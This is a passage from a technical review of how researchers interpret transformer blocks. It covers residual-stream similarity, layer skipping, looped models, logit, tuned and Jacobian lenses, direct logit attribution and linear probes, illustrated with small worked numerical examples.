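A score of 1 means that one matrix reproduces the block's effect exactly. Across GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models, the scores were around 0.99.

Much of this result follows from the updates being short, rather than from how blocks compute. The best matrix does at least as well as a multiple of the identity, which predicts that the block only rescales the state. If the updates are a tenth as long as the states and at right angles to them, that prediction alone scores $1/1.01$, or about 0.99, no matter how nonlinear the computation that produced the updates.

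Razzhigaev and colleagues partly attribute the result to the small size of each block's output. Linearity fell substantially when they subtracted each state from the next, leaving only the updates. They also found that some layers of OPT-1.3B were far from linear on a few tokens, which an average over tokens hides. An earlier study of BERT, *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), found that a linear map left 30 to 60% of the variance in the MLPs' part of the embeddings unexplained. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the linearity score to text and image tokens in multimodal models, with and without the carried-over stream.

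One training experiment by Razzhigaev and colleagues is stronger evidence that similar states don't mean inactive blocks. They trained small Mistral-style models with an extra penalty that pushed neighbouring states towards a cosine of 1. The 650-million-parameter model's average on the SuperGLUE language benchmark rose from 43.3 to 46.1, and its blocks became less linear. If similar states meant idle blocks, the score should have fallen. The researchers guess that the model compensated for the reduced variety between states with more nonlinear processing in the updates.

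### A change halfway up the stack

Comparing updates with the stream reveals patterns that comparing neighbouring states hides. Csordás and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (8, 14 and 32 billion), mostly on ten random problems from GSM8K, a grade-school maths dataset. They chose maths because earlier studies had found performance on it especially sensitive to removing layers.

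In Llama 3.1 70B, neighbouring states have a cosine close to 1 at every depth, but the relative length of the updates varies. It stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle, and rises again in the last few blocks. The drop is steepest for attention.

The cosine between a block's update and the stream changes at the same depth. It is near zero in the first block, which the researchers interpret as the block gathering context from nearby tokens. It is then mostly positive briefly, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half, so the blocks there tend to remove what is in the stream. Around the middle it turns positive and stays positive.

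The cosines look similar in the other models, but the update lengths vary. Updates shrink less in the upper half of the Qwen models, especially the 14B. Qwen 3 32B uses all its layers, and its early layers matter less than its late ones.

Csordás and colleagues note two weaknesses in their interpretation of the cosine. Models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so an update can be at right angles to the stream without adding a new feature. And if a block erases one feature while writing another, the cosine reflects only the erasure.

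Researchers who know what to look for can avoid some of this by comparing updates with a single meaningful direction. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, takes pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" and finds the main direction in which a model's states differ between the true and the false one. Across 14 small models, attention contributed more along this direction than the MLP did at the depth where truth was easiest to read. One block later, the MLP's output pointed against it. Removing the component along this direction made truth readable again in 17 of 18 tests, while removing a random direction changed nothing. A cosine with the whole stream would probably miss this, since the truth direction is one among thousands.

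### Late blocks write little but matter for the next token

If small updates meant small contributions, skipping a block in the upper half of Llama 3.1 70B should hardly matter. Csordás and colleagues tested this by running each prompt twice, once normally and once with block $s$ skipped, so that the state entering it passed unchanged to the next block. They then measured how much each later block's update changed, relative to its normal length:

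$$\frac{\lVert u_l - \bar u_l\rVert}{\lVert u_l\rVert},$$

where $\bar u_l$ is the update in the run with the skip. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so a low result means that none of the tokens they tested was much affected.

Skipping a block in the first half of the model greatly changed later blocks' updates, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. This suggests that late blocks do not build much on one another's results. But the late blocks mattered as much as the early ones to the model's output probabilities.

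The toy block shows how this can happen. Suppose it is the last block in its model, and the output matrix gives "Paris" the vector $(1, 10)$ and "Lyon" the vector $(1, -10)$. Without the update, the stream $(10, 0)$ normalizes to about $(1.41, 0)$, and both tokens score 1.41, so they are equally likely. With the update, the stream becomes $(10, 1)$, which normalizes to about $(1.41, 0.14)$. "Paris" then scores 2.81 and "Lyon" 0, which gives "Paris" a 94% chance. Although the update is only a tenth as long as the stream, it has this effect because it lies in the direction that separates the two tokens.

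This finding is strong evidence against using size alone to support the contribution claim. The weak effect on later blocks is less surprising, because removing a short vector from a long residual stream vector barely changes the normalized input to the next block. The effect on the output cannot be inferred from size, so it had to be measured.

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers skipped a block only at positions up to a chosen token and measured the effects only at later tokens. Skipping a block in the second half of the model now had hardly any effect on later computation, apart from a few special layers at the top. It also affected later predictions much less than skipping an early block did. So when Llama 3.1 70B predicts a token, it seems to make little use of the upper blocks' outputs at earlier positions. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the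 model mainly refines the current prediction, and the logit lens results in the same paper are consistent with this.

A third version tested for direct connections by subtracting one block's contribution from the input to a later block, without letting the change spread through the blocks between. Most pairs of blocks showed little effect, but a few showed a strong one, and these were not always close together. When the researchers measured only the effect on later tokens, the remaining pairs resembled induction heads. The same map for Qwen 3 32B showed a single layer that moves most features from earlier layers to later tokens at once. Neither the length nor the direction of an update would have revealed these connections.

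### Do similarity scores predict importance?

Men and colleagues found that a layer's Block Influence correlated positively with the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) after they removed that layer. Block Influence also worked better than the other scores they tried for choosing which layers to delete, though the relative size of the update came close.

The last block was an exception to Men and colleagues' theory, which implies that the deepest blocks are the most dispensable. In Llama 2 7B, removing it raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Most of the increase came from its MLP, since removing only the MLP gave 12.35 and removing only attention gave 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the final MLP works as part of the classifier that picks the next token.

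The score did less well in later tests. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) removed individual layers from Mistral, Pythia and OLMo models and measured the drop in accuracy on ten datasets. Cosine scores had only some correlation with the drop. The paper also constructs a model that answers every question correctly but gets every question wrong when one layer is removed, even though that layer's score can be made arbitrarily small. The layer only needs to write a tiny signal that later layers depend on, much as the choice between "Paris" and "Lyon" depended on a short update.

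Gahtan and colleagues skipped layers in order of Block Influence, lowest first, and recorded how many each of eight models could lose before its perplexity rose by more than 10%. They tried skipping one, two, four, six and eight layers.

| Model | Layers | Most skipped within the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1 |
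| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 2 |

High similarity between neighbouring states does not guarantee that a model can do without any of its layers. In OLMo-2-1B, neighbouring states have an average CKA of 0.97, yet the model could not tolerate skipping even the layer that the score ranked as least important. Across the eight models, those with a lower $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$ tolerated more skipped layers (a correlation of −0.90), but $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$ also tends to fall as models get deeper. Its correlation with the share of layers skipped was weaker, at −0.74, and was no longer statistically significant when OLMo-2-1B was excluded. Gahtan and colleagues call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

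The choice of similarity score also matters. Gahtan and colleagues ranked layers a second way, by how much leaving each one out lowered $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$. Skipping two layers raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B from 4.6 to 5.8 under the Block Influence ranking and to 662 under the $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ ranking. The two rankings were slightly negatively correlated, even though both are based on similarities between the same states. Block Influence is a reasonable first guess at which layer to delete, but a low score is weak evidence that a block contributes little.

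### Harder problems and deeper models

Deeper models generally perform better. Csordás and colleagues confirmed this on 132 base models from a public leaderboard, even after controlling for the width of the stream and of the MLPs. This is surprising, given that upper layers write little and hardly build on one another. Csordás and colleagues therefore asked whether models use more of their depth on problems that take more steps.

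For individual prompts, they replaced one token's state at one depth with an average state, which erased the information specific to that token, and checked how much the answer changed. They also traced the answer back to the tokens with integrated gradients, a derivative-based method. In a short arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and had little effect after that. Tokens from later steps of the calculation did not stay important for longer.

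For whole datasets, they gave each layer a weight $e_l$ for its effect on later tokens and calculated an average depth:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

$d$ did not rise with the difficulty level of problems in the MATH dataset or with the number of facts a model had to chain together in MQuAKE, which suggests that harder problems do not use more layers. Each level had only 20 examples, however, so a small trend could have gone undetected.

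Csordás and colleagues then compared a shallow model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with a deeper one, Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller one's, and measured the size of the error relative to the state. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up each model. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

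The maps support only part of this. They show that the two models hold similar information at similar stages, to the extent that a linear map can capture it. But each state includes the contributions of all the blocks below, and two blocks can produce similar states through different calculations. The experiment also used only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days.

A transformer doesn't have to use a fixed amount of depth. In models of 244 million parameters trained from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation extended into higher layers. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers several times. Fine-tuning the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B on similar problems had only a marginal effect. These last results come from inspecting a handful of examples by hand.

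### Looped models and the limits of cosine

A looped model runs the same stack of blocks many times, so a researcher can compare a block's output with the output of that very block, weights and all, one loop earlier. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, did this for four models, whose loops range from four blocks in Huginn-0125 to 24 in Ouro 1.4B. On 256 GSM8K problems, they measured how far the state after each block was from its value at the 128th recurrence:

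$$\lVert h_{l,r} - h_{l,128}\rVert,$$

where $r$ counts the loops. In Huginn-0125, Parcae 770M and a Llama model retrofitted with a loop, the distance quickly fell close to zero. In Ouro the states kept drifting.

The change from one loop to the next also becomes small in Ouro, but small changes can still add up to a large one, just as the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ grows without limit. A researcher who looked only at successive steps might therefore mistake the shrinking changes for convergence.

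After a looped model converges, each block's output matches its output one loop earlier, but it can still differ from the block's input. Suppose a full loop returns the state $X$ to itself. Block 1 can still change $X$ into a different state $B_1(X)$, and a loop that starts from there returns to $B_1(X)$. Each block's output therefore has its own fixed point, and the state goes through the same cycle on every loop.

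Blayney and colleagues also found a case where a high cosine wrongly suggests convergence. They built 12-layer looped models with random weights, varying where normalization takes place and whether each loop receives the original input again (input injection). Pre-norm models without input injection soon reached a high cosine with their state at the 128th loop, but the stream was growing without limit, and each new update was tiny relative to what had accumulated. For example, if a model added $(1, 0)$ on every loop, its states at loops 64 and 128 would have a cosine of exactly 1 but be 64 apart.

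The most interesting result for the mechanism claim is a proof that, in a looped model, similar states imply similar attention. Let $X$ and $X'$ be the inputs to one attention head in successive loops, with one row per token. The head's scores are $XMX^\top/\sqrt d$, where $M = W_Q W_K^\top$ combines the query and key matrices and $d$ is the size of the head. Because the weights are shared, $M$ is the same in both loops, and the difference between the scores splits into two terms:

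$$X'MX'^\top - XMX^\top = (X' - X)\,M\,X'^\top + X\,M\,(X' - X)^\top.$$

Each term contains the change $X' - X$ once. Normalization keeps the inputs below some size $B$, so each term is at most $B\,\lVert M\rVert\,\lVert X'-X\rVert$. The softmax that turns scores into attention weights can't magnify a difference and in fact at least halves it. If $P$ and $P'$ are the two attention patterns, then

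$$\lVert P' - P\rVert \le \frac{B\,\lVert M\rVert}{\sqrt d}\,\lVert X' - X\rVert.$$

As a block's inputs stabilize, its attention pattern must stabilize too. In this case, a block's outputs constrain its internal computation, because the outputs of one block are the inputs to the next.

The measurements agree with the proof. Over eight loops, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to the same layer's pattern in other loops. This was true even of Ouro, although its attention behaviour drifted when it ran for many more than the four loops it was trained on. Blayney and colleagues then trained small Parcae models in which a number $\rho$ sets how much of the stream carries over to the next loop. They trained the models with at most 16 loops and then ran them for up to 128. With $\rho = 0.25$, attention behaviour and perplexity stayed stable beyond 16 loops. With $\rho = 1$, which carries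 over the whole stream as an ordinary residual connection does, the stream kept growing, attention behaviour drifted and perplexity rose.

The proof shows that a head is repeating itself, but not what the head attends to or why. It also depends on comparing a block with itself. Neighbouring blocks in Llama 3.1 70B have states with a cosine similarity close to 1, but their attention patterns can be completely different because each block has its own query and key matrices.

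## Translating block outputs into predicted words

Every language model has an output matrix that converts its final state into a score for each token. Block states and updates have as many entries as the final state, so researchers can multiply them by the same matrix and see which tokens score highest. Those tokens can suggest what an update is about, which its length and direction alone don't show.

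### The logit lens

A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the simplest version, the logit lens, in 2020. The researcher takes the state $h_l$ at one token position, applies the model's final normalization, multiplies the result by the output matrix $W_U$, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\bigr).$$

As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out, this leaves out the rest of the model. In a model with $L$ blocks, the final state is

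$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} u_k,$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. It shows what the model would predict if every remaining block added nothing.

Suppose the toy block sits in the middle of a model with the same output vectors as before, $(1, 10)$ for "Paris" and $(1, -10)$ for "Lyon". The lens gives "Paris" a probability of 50% before the block and 94% after it. Between attention and the MLP, however, the residual stream is $(10, 3)$, and the lens gives "Paris" over 99.9%. Applying the lens only before and after the block would miss this overshoot.

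On GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from one layer to the next, which made it natural to think of a middle state as a rough draft of the prediction. The results were worse on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that the top word was often just the input token in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M. They also compared the lens's average probabilities over many texts with the model's own. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

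### The tuned lens

The later updates may not average out to zero, so replacing them with zero can give the output matrix an input unlike any it normally receives. Layers may also represent the same thing in different ways. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, a layer can store a concept along any direction that suits the next steps of the computation, and only the last layers have to match the output matrix. Belrose and colleagues saw signs of this in Pythia 12B. The covariance of the state's entries (how they vary together) became less similar as the layers got further apart, even after they removed two outlying dimensions that dominated the comparison.

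Their tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the correct next word, so learning facts that are missing from the model would not lower the translator's training loss. Training a full set of translators takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

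Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters, using 16.4 million tokens of text per model. Its predictions had much lower perplexity and far less bias than the logit lens's. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, but did worse on layers whose covariance was less similar to that of its own layer.

A lens can predict well from features that the model does not use. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" therefore tests whether the same features affect both the tuned lens and the model. The researchers searched for the directions whose removal from the state most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions while the model was running. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the model, with a rank correlation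 of 0.89. In another test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the state's values along the ten most important directions with values from a different text. The lens's prediction and the model's output shifted in more similar ways at later layers, and the shifts were somewhat more similar with the tuned lens than with the logit lens.

### Jacobian lenses and hidden intermediate steps

Predicting the final output is a questionable test for a tool meant to show what a middle layer contains. To answer a question in two steps, a model may need an intermediate result that never appears in the output. Training a lens to match the output does not train it to show that result.

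Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a prompt that leads to "red" by way of Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way up the model. The logit lens showed only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58%, then "Mars" and later "red" in the upper layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output came almost entirely from the constant $b_l$, which is the same for every text.

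Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, starts from a causal question: if the state at layer $l$ changed slightly, how would the final states change? For one text, the answer is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. The researchers average it over 1,000 texts, over positions $t$, and over the current and all later positions $t'$:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l h_l)\bigr).$$

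When $J_l$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Hewitt objected that a change in the stream affects every later block. The Jacobian lens includes those effects, but only for small changes and only on average. Because it covers later positions, it can also pick up words the model is likely to use later in the text. On the Mars prompt, it showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

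Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on all six, and the tuned lens did worst. When the researchers instead scored the lenses on predicting the model's next token, the tuned lens did best and the Jacobian lens did worst.

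The researchers also tested whether the model uses the directions that the Jacobian lens identifies. Asked to think of a sport and then name it, Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer". When they replaced the state's "Soccer" component with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Swapping intermediate concepts changed the answer substantially more often with the Jacobian lens's directions than with the other two lenses' directions. These swaps are better evidence about the computation than a plausible list of words.

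Several extensions have followed:

- Gurnee and colleagues' **template lens** handles words that span several tokens. It averages the states at the ends of passages that lead up to a given word. On one transcript, the Jacobian lens showed only "black" and "ext", while the template lens showed "blackmail". It sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.
- Their **oracle lens** trains a model to describe a state in short phrases. It costs much more, and accounts for an average of 31% of the variance in (rescaled) states from Claude Haiku 4.5.
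- The **R-lens** changes how the derivatives pass backwards through the model. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides it for eight models. On a test of detecting uncertainty in Qwen3.5, *U-Space* (2026) found no improvement over the Jacobian lens in the early layers.

Barez and colleagues report that the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5's layers. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports a failure to reproduce the method on GPT-2, a much smaller model.

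The logit lens also remains useful. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (*Reading Between the Dots*, 2026) asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as what the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon add up to, and followed each question with a row of meaningless dots. When restricted to number tokens, the logit lens showed the first atomic number at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. A Jacobian lens showed the same three peaks, with accuracies within two percentage points of the logit lens's.

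### Splitting a score among the blocks

A lens applied to a block state mixes together everything the model has written so far. Direct logit attribution applies the output matrix to each update separately. Let $w_t$ be token $t$'s row of the output matrix, with the learned constants of the final normalization multiplied in, and let $s$ be the root mean square of the final state. The token's score is then $w_t \cdot h_L / s$. Replacing $h_L$ with its sum gives

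$$z_t = \frac{w_t \cdot h_0}{s} + \sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{w_t \cdot a_k}{s} + \frac{w_t \cdot m_k}{s}\right).$$

Each term is one sublayer's share of the score, and a block's two terms add up to the block's share. Researchers usually compare the shares for two tokens, because raising every token's score by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

If the toy block is the last in its model, the final state is $(10, 1)$ and $s$ is about 7.11.

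| Source | Vector | Share for "Paris" | Share for "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything before the block | (10, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Attention | (0, 3) | 4.22 | −4.22 |
| MLP | (0, −2) | −2.81 | 2.81 |
| Total | (10, 1) | 2.81 | 0 |

The shares add up exactly because $s$ comes from the same run. But a share only approximates how much the score would fall without that component, because removing the component also changes $s$, which rescales all the other shares.

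The error can be large. Suppose the stream is $(10, 0)$ and the last block adds another $(10, 0)$. Attribution gives the block half of every token's score, but skipping the block would change nothing, since normalization discards length. Attribution can also miss a real effect. Suppose "Paris" has the output vector $(1, 0)$ and "Lyon" $(-1, 0)$, and the last block adds $(0, 4)$ to a stream of $(3, 0)$. Attribution gives the block a share of zero for both words, but the block lengthens the stream, so normalization moves both scores toward zero and the probability of "Paris" falls from 94% to 85%.

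Direct attribution also ignores indirect effects, which is a separate simplification from fixing $s$. An early block may add nothing towards "Paris" itself but supply information that a later block needs to produce it. In that case, direct attribution assigns the whole contribution to the later block.

### When a later block erases an earlier one

Suppose block 3 writes a vector that adds 5 to the score of "bottom". Block 20 detects the vector and subtracts it, which lowers the score by 5, and no block in between uses it. Ignoring changes in $s$, the effects are as follows.

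| Skipped | Share of the score | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | +5 | 0 |
| Block 20 | −5 | +5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Both blocks get large shares, though together they change nothing. Skipping block 3 has no effect, because block 20 then has nothing to subtract. The attribution is correct about what each block added, but it would be wrong to conclude that block 3 is one of the reasons the model answers "bottom". (In real models, skipping a block can also cause later components to compensate.)

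Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case like this in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight attention heads per layer. They measured how much of a component's output $b$ remained in a later state $a$ with the projection ratio

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none is left. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell close to 0 during attention in the third. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction, together removing about 91% of the early head's output in the median case.

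To check that these six heads were responding to the early head, the researchers subtracted the early head's output from the input the six heads used to compute their values. The ratio after the third layer's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the removal depended on the early head's output.

The early head and the erasing heads also got opposing attributions. Across predictions on 30 samples of training text, the two sets had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads offset about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution on average. Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts whose answers happened to match the early head's usual output. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", to which the model answers "bottom". According to attribution, the head favoured "bottom" over "top". But its attribution hardly changed when the researchers replaced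 its input with unrelated text 300 times, so the head was not using information about cupboards. The same replacement strongly affected four other heads with high attributions.

This evidence comes from one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues don't claim that erasure is common. They recommend testing attributions on prompts with different answers and combining them with activation patching. The same problem can affect whole blocks, because the vector lasted from the first layer to the third and would count towards the first block's share.

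Cancellation appears to be widespread. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) divided token scores among individual neurons and attention channels in 18 models. The contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net score, so a net score of 1 would be the sum of about +8 and −7. A single prediction depended on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when measured by absolute size, but only dozens when measured against the net score. In one 12-layer model, keeping eight components at a position and setting the others there to zero still produced the same token, while keeping eight random components never did in 115 predictions.

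Oskin also found that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the state it received, regardless of what the model is about to predict. If so, the words decoded from a layer's whole update may mostly reflect this fixed function.

### Matching updates to passages in the training text

In *Beyond Self-Attention*, Pather interpreted a block's output by finding other texts that produced a similar vector and checking what came next in them. This method doesn't require the output matrix or a search for words that the vector resembles.

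The model was a transformer with six blocks and about 10 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's plays. Its tokens are single characters. Pather collected all 858,923 distinct ten-character strings in the training text and chose 20,000 of them as prompts. For each prompt and each block, the procedure was:

1. Record the MLP's output at the last character.
2. Find every string in the training text whose MLP output in that block has a cosine similarity above a threshold.
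3. Count which characters follow those strings in the plays.
4. Multiply each block's counts by a weight, add them up over the six blocks and convert the total into probabilities.

For the prompt "And only l", the first block alone matched 94 strings, including "hat only l", "l gladly l" and "ur Henry l". Their next characters came close to the model's prediction:

| Next character | Model | Matched strings |
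|---|---|---|
| i | 43.7% | 38.9% |
| o | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| a | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| e | 16.0% | 13.9% |

The first block alone gave a poor prediction for "hing tremb". The model gave "l" a probability of 99.9%, but the matched strings made "e" the most likely. Adding the other blocks corrected this.

Pather measured the fit with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance averaged 0.17 over the 20,000 prompts, with a worst case of 0.9994. For comparison, Pather trained three more copies of the model from different random starting points. Their predictions differed from the original's by about 0.11 on average, so the approximation's average error was slightly larger than the difference caused by retraining.

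The result is weaker evidence about blocks than the average suggests. Pather chose the thresholds and weights by hand. The prompts came from the training text, so each prompt was one of its own matches, and part of the fit comes from looking up what followed it in the plays. The weights are also very unequal, at 6 for the fifth block, 1.5 for the fourth, and 0.1 or less for the others. For "And only l", the fourth and fifth blocks supply nearly all of the final approximation.

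The procedure matches only the MLP outputs, not each block's whole update. Pather found that the sum of the MLP outputs alone pointed in roughly the same direction as the final state, but stressed that removing attention would have changed those outputs.

Pather acknowledges that the procedure and the model might reach similar answers in different ways, but suspects that they work alike. To support this, Pather trained vectors that made the model predict particular characters. For "med me Aut", the last block's MLP output was most similar to the vectors for "o" and "h", the same characters predicted from its matched strings. Pather chose this example for its close agreement. The example suggests that the output favours those characters, but not that the MLP compares prompts with passages from the plays.

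### What a list of words leaves out

A vocabulary readout describes the vector at one position, not how attention brought information there. If a block's update decodes to "Paris", the readout is the same whether a head copied the answer or the MLP produced it. Some of what a block writes may also only affect where later heads attend, and it can change the prediction a great deal without resembling the vector for any word.

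Some differences between states also have little or no effect on the words' relative scores. In the toy model, the output matrix's vectors for "Paris" and "Lyon" have the same first entry, so the first entry of the state changes both scores equally. A later MLP could still use that entry. Real output matrices have many more rows than columns, and every direction may have some effect on the relative scores, but a direction with little effect can still change what the next block computes.

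Oskin found a related problem when testing whether one component's output drives another in the middle of the model. Translating the first component's output through the output matrix, but the second's input through its own layer's representation, gave a correlation of −0.02, which suggested no connection. Translating both through the representation at the second component's layer gave 0.28.

Many intermediate results have no corresponding word. Oskin could assign only a little over a quarter of what drives a neuron to recognizable groups of tokens. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, reconstructing a state from a few of the Jacobian lens's word directions never captured more than 10% of the variance. Sonnet 4.5 could also use information whose name didn't appear in the lens's output. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage, the model correctly supplied an adjective,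 but "adjective" was never among the lens's top words. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage.

Even a correct list of words can omit how the words relate. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" might together represent the fact that a spider has eight legs, or they might be three separate associations.

Direct logit attribution measures exactly how much a block added directly to a token's score, given the final scale. It is most useful for late blocks, because few later blocks can use or erase their output. For an early block, a large direct contribution is only a reason to run an intervention. Lenses applied to states give less direct evidence about any one block. If "Paris" becomes readable after block 20, that block may have produced the answer, or it may have moved an existing answer into a direction the lens can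 detect.

None of these methods gives much support to the mechanism claim, because different calculations can produce the same vector and so the same words. When DeepSeek V3 answered Brauer and colleagues' arithmetic questions wrongly, both atomic numbers were still readable at the dots, but their sum was missing. This readout locates the failure in the addition, but it doesn't explain how the model adds the numbers when it answers correctly.

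## Information present in a block output and information the model uses

Translating a block output into words can only reveal information that resembles a word. To look for other information, such as a person's year of birth or the depth of a nested bracket, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the property from the recorded vector. Probes are quick to train and often very accurate, but an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the property, because a block output may contain information that no later step uses. Researchers can also overlook information that the model does use if it accounts for very little of the block output.

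### Training a probe and choosing a control

To find out whether the state after some block contains birth years, a researcher runs the model on thousands of names, records the state $h_j$ at the end of each name, and pairs it with the known year $f_j$. A linear probe predicts the year as $w \cdot h_j + b$. Training leaves the language model unchanged and looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

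$$\sum_j (w \cdot h_j + b - f_j)^2.$$

The researcher then scores the probe on names left out of its training. For numbers, the usual score is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse predictions. For categories such as parts of speech, the probe is a classifier and the score is its accuracy.

A good probe score means that a simple calculation can recover the property from the state. The probe may have done some of the computation, so the score doesn't show that the model computed the property. *Excess Separability* (2026) explains in a short literature review that a flexible enough probe can recover anything the input determines, so a score is informative only when compared with a control.

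One control replaces the real labels with random ones, for instance by giving every word an arbitrary category. Barez and colleagues describe the usual measure, called selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}.$$

High selectivity suggests that the probe did more than memorize, but low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity throughout training for the length and depth of grammatical dependencies. The random labels were easier to learn because a probe could learn them from the word alone, whereas these properties depend on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so the negative values did not mean that the models were learning nothing about sentence structure.

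Another control makes the same predictions without the language model's activations. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026), a probe on the residual stream of Qwen3-32B predicted which of an agent's tool calls depended on one another. A decoder given only word overlap, tool names and positions scored 0.830, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.039 higher, which was a statistically significant difference, but most of its performance didn't require activations.

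A low score from a linear probe is only weak evidence that the model lacks a property, because the model may encode the property nonlinearly in the probed vector or keep it at another token position.

### Quantities the model represents but does not pass on

Some information in block outputs goes unused because of the architecture alone. After the last block, the states at earlier positions can't affect the next token, although a probe may still decode a great deal from them.

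Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a less obvious case by choosing a task with a known formula. They trained transformers with ten blocks to find one digit of a number written in another base. The prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, counted from the right and starting at zero. The answer is

$$y = \lfloor N / B^D \rfloor \bmod B.$$

For example, 255 is $15 \times 16 + 15$, so in base 16 its digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15, and the answer for position 2 is 00. The numbers ran from 0 to 999 and the bases from 2 to 30. Three models trained from different random starting points averaged 99.83% on number and base combinations not in their training data.

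The formula suggests a sequence of steps: calculate $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down, and take the remainder after division by $B$. Darade and Thorat trained linear probes on the state after every block to predict the result of each step. They numbered the blocks from 0.

| Quantity | Where the probe did best | $R^2$ | $R^2$ from $N$, $B$ and $D$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | $D$ token, after block 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
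| $N/B^D$ | $D$ token, after block 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down | $D$ token, after block 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Final answer | Output position, after block 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The $D$ token comes after $N$ and $B$ in the prompt, so its state can contain information about both. The quantities become most readable in roughly the order they appear in the formula, and a linear calculation on the raw inputs does much worse. This evidence suggests that the model follows the formula.

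In a control, probes on untrained copies of the networks also did well, sometimes nearly as well as probes on the trained ones, which weakens that conclusion. For the two quotients, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score.

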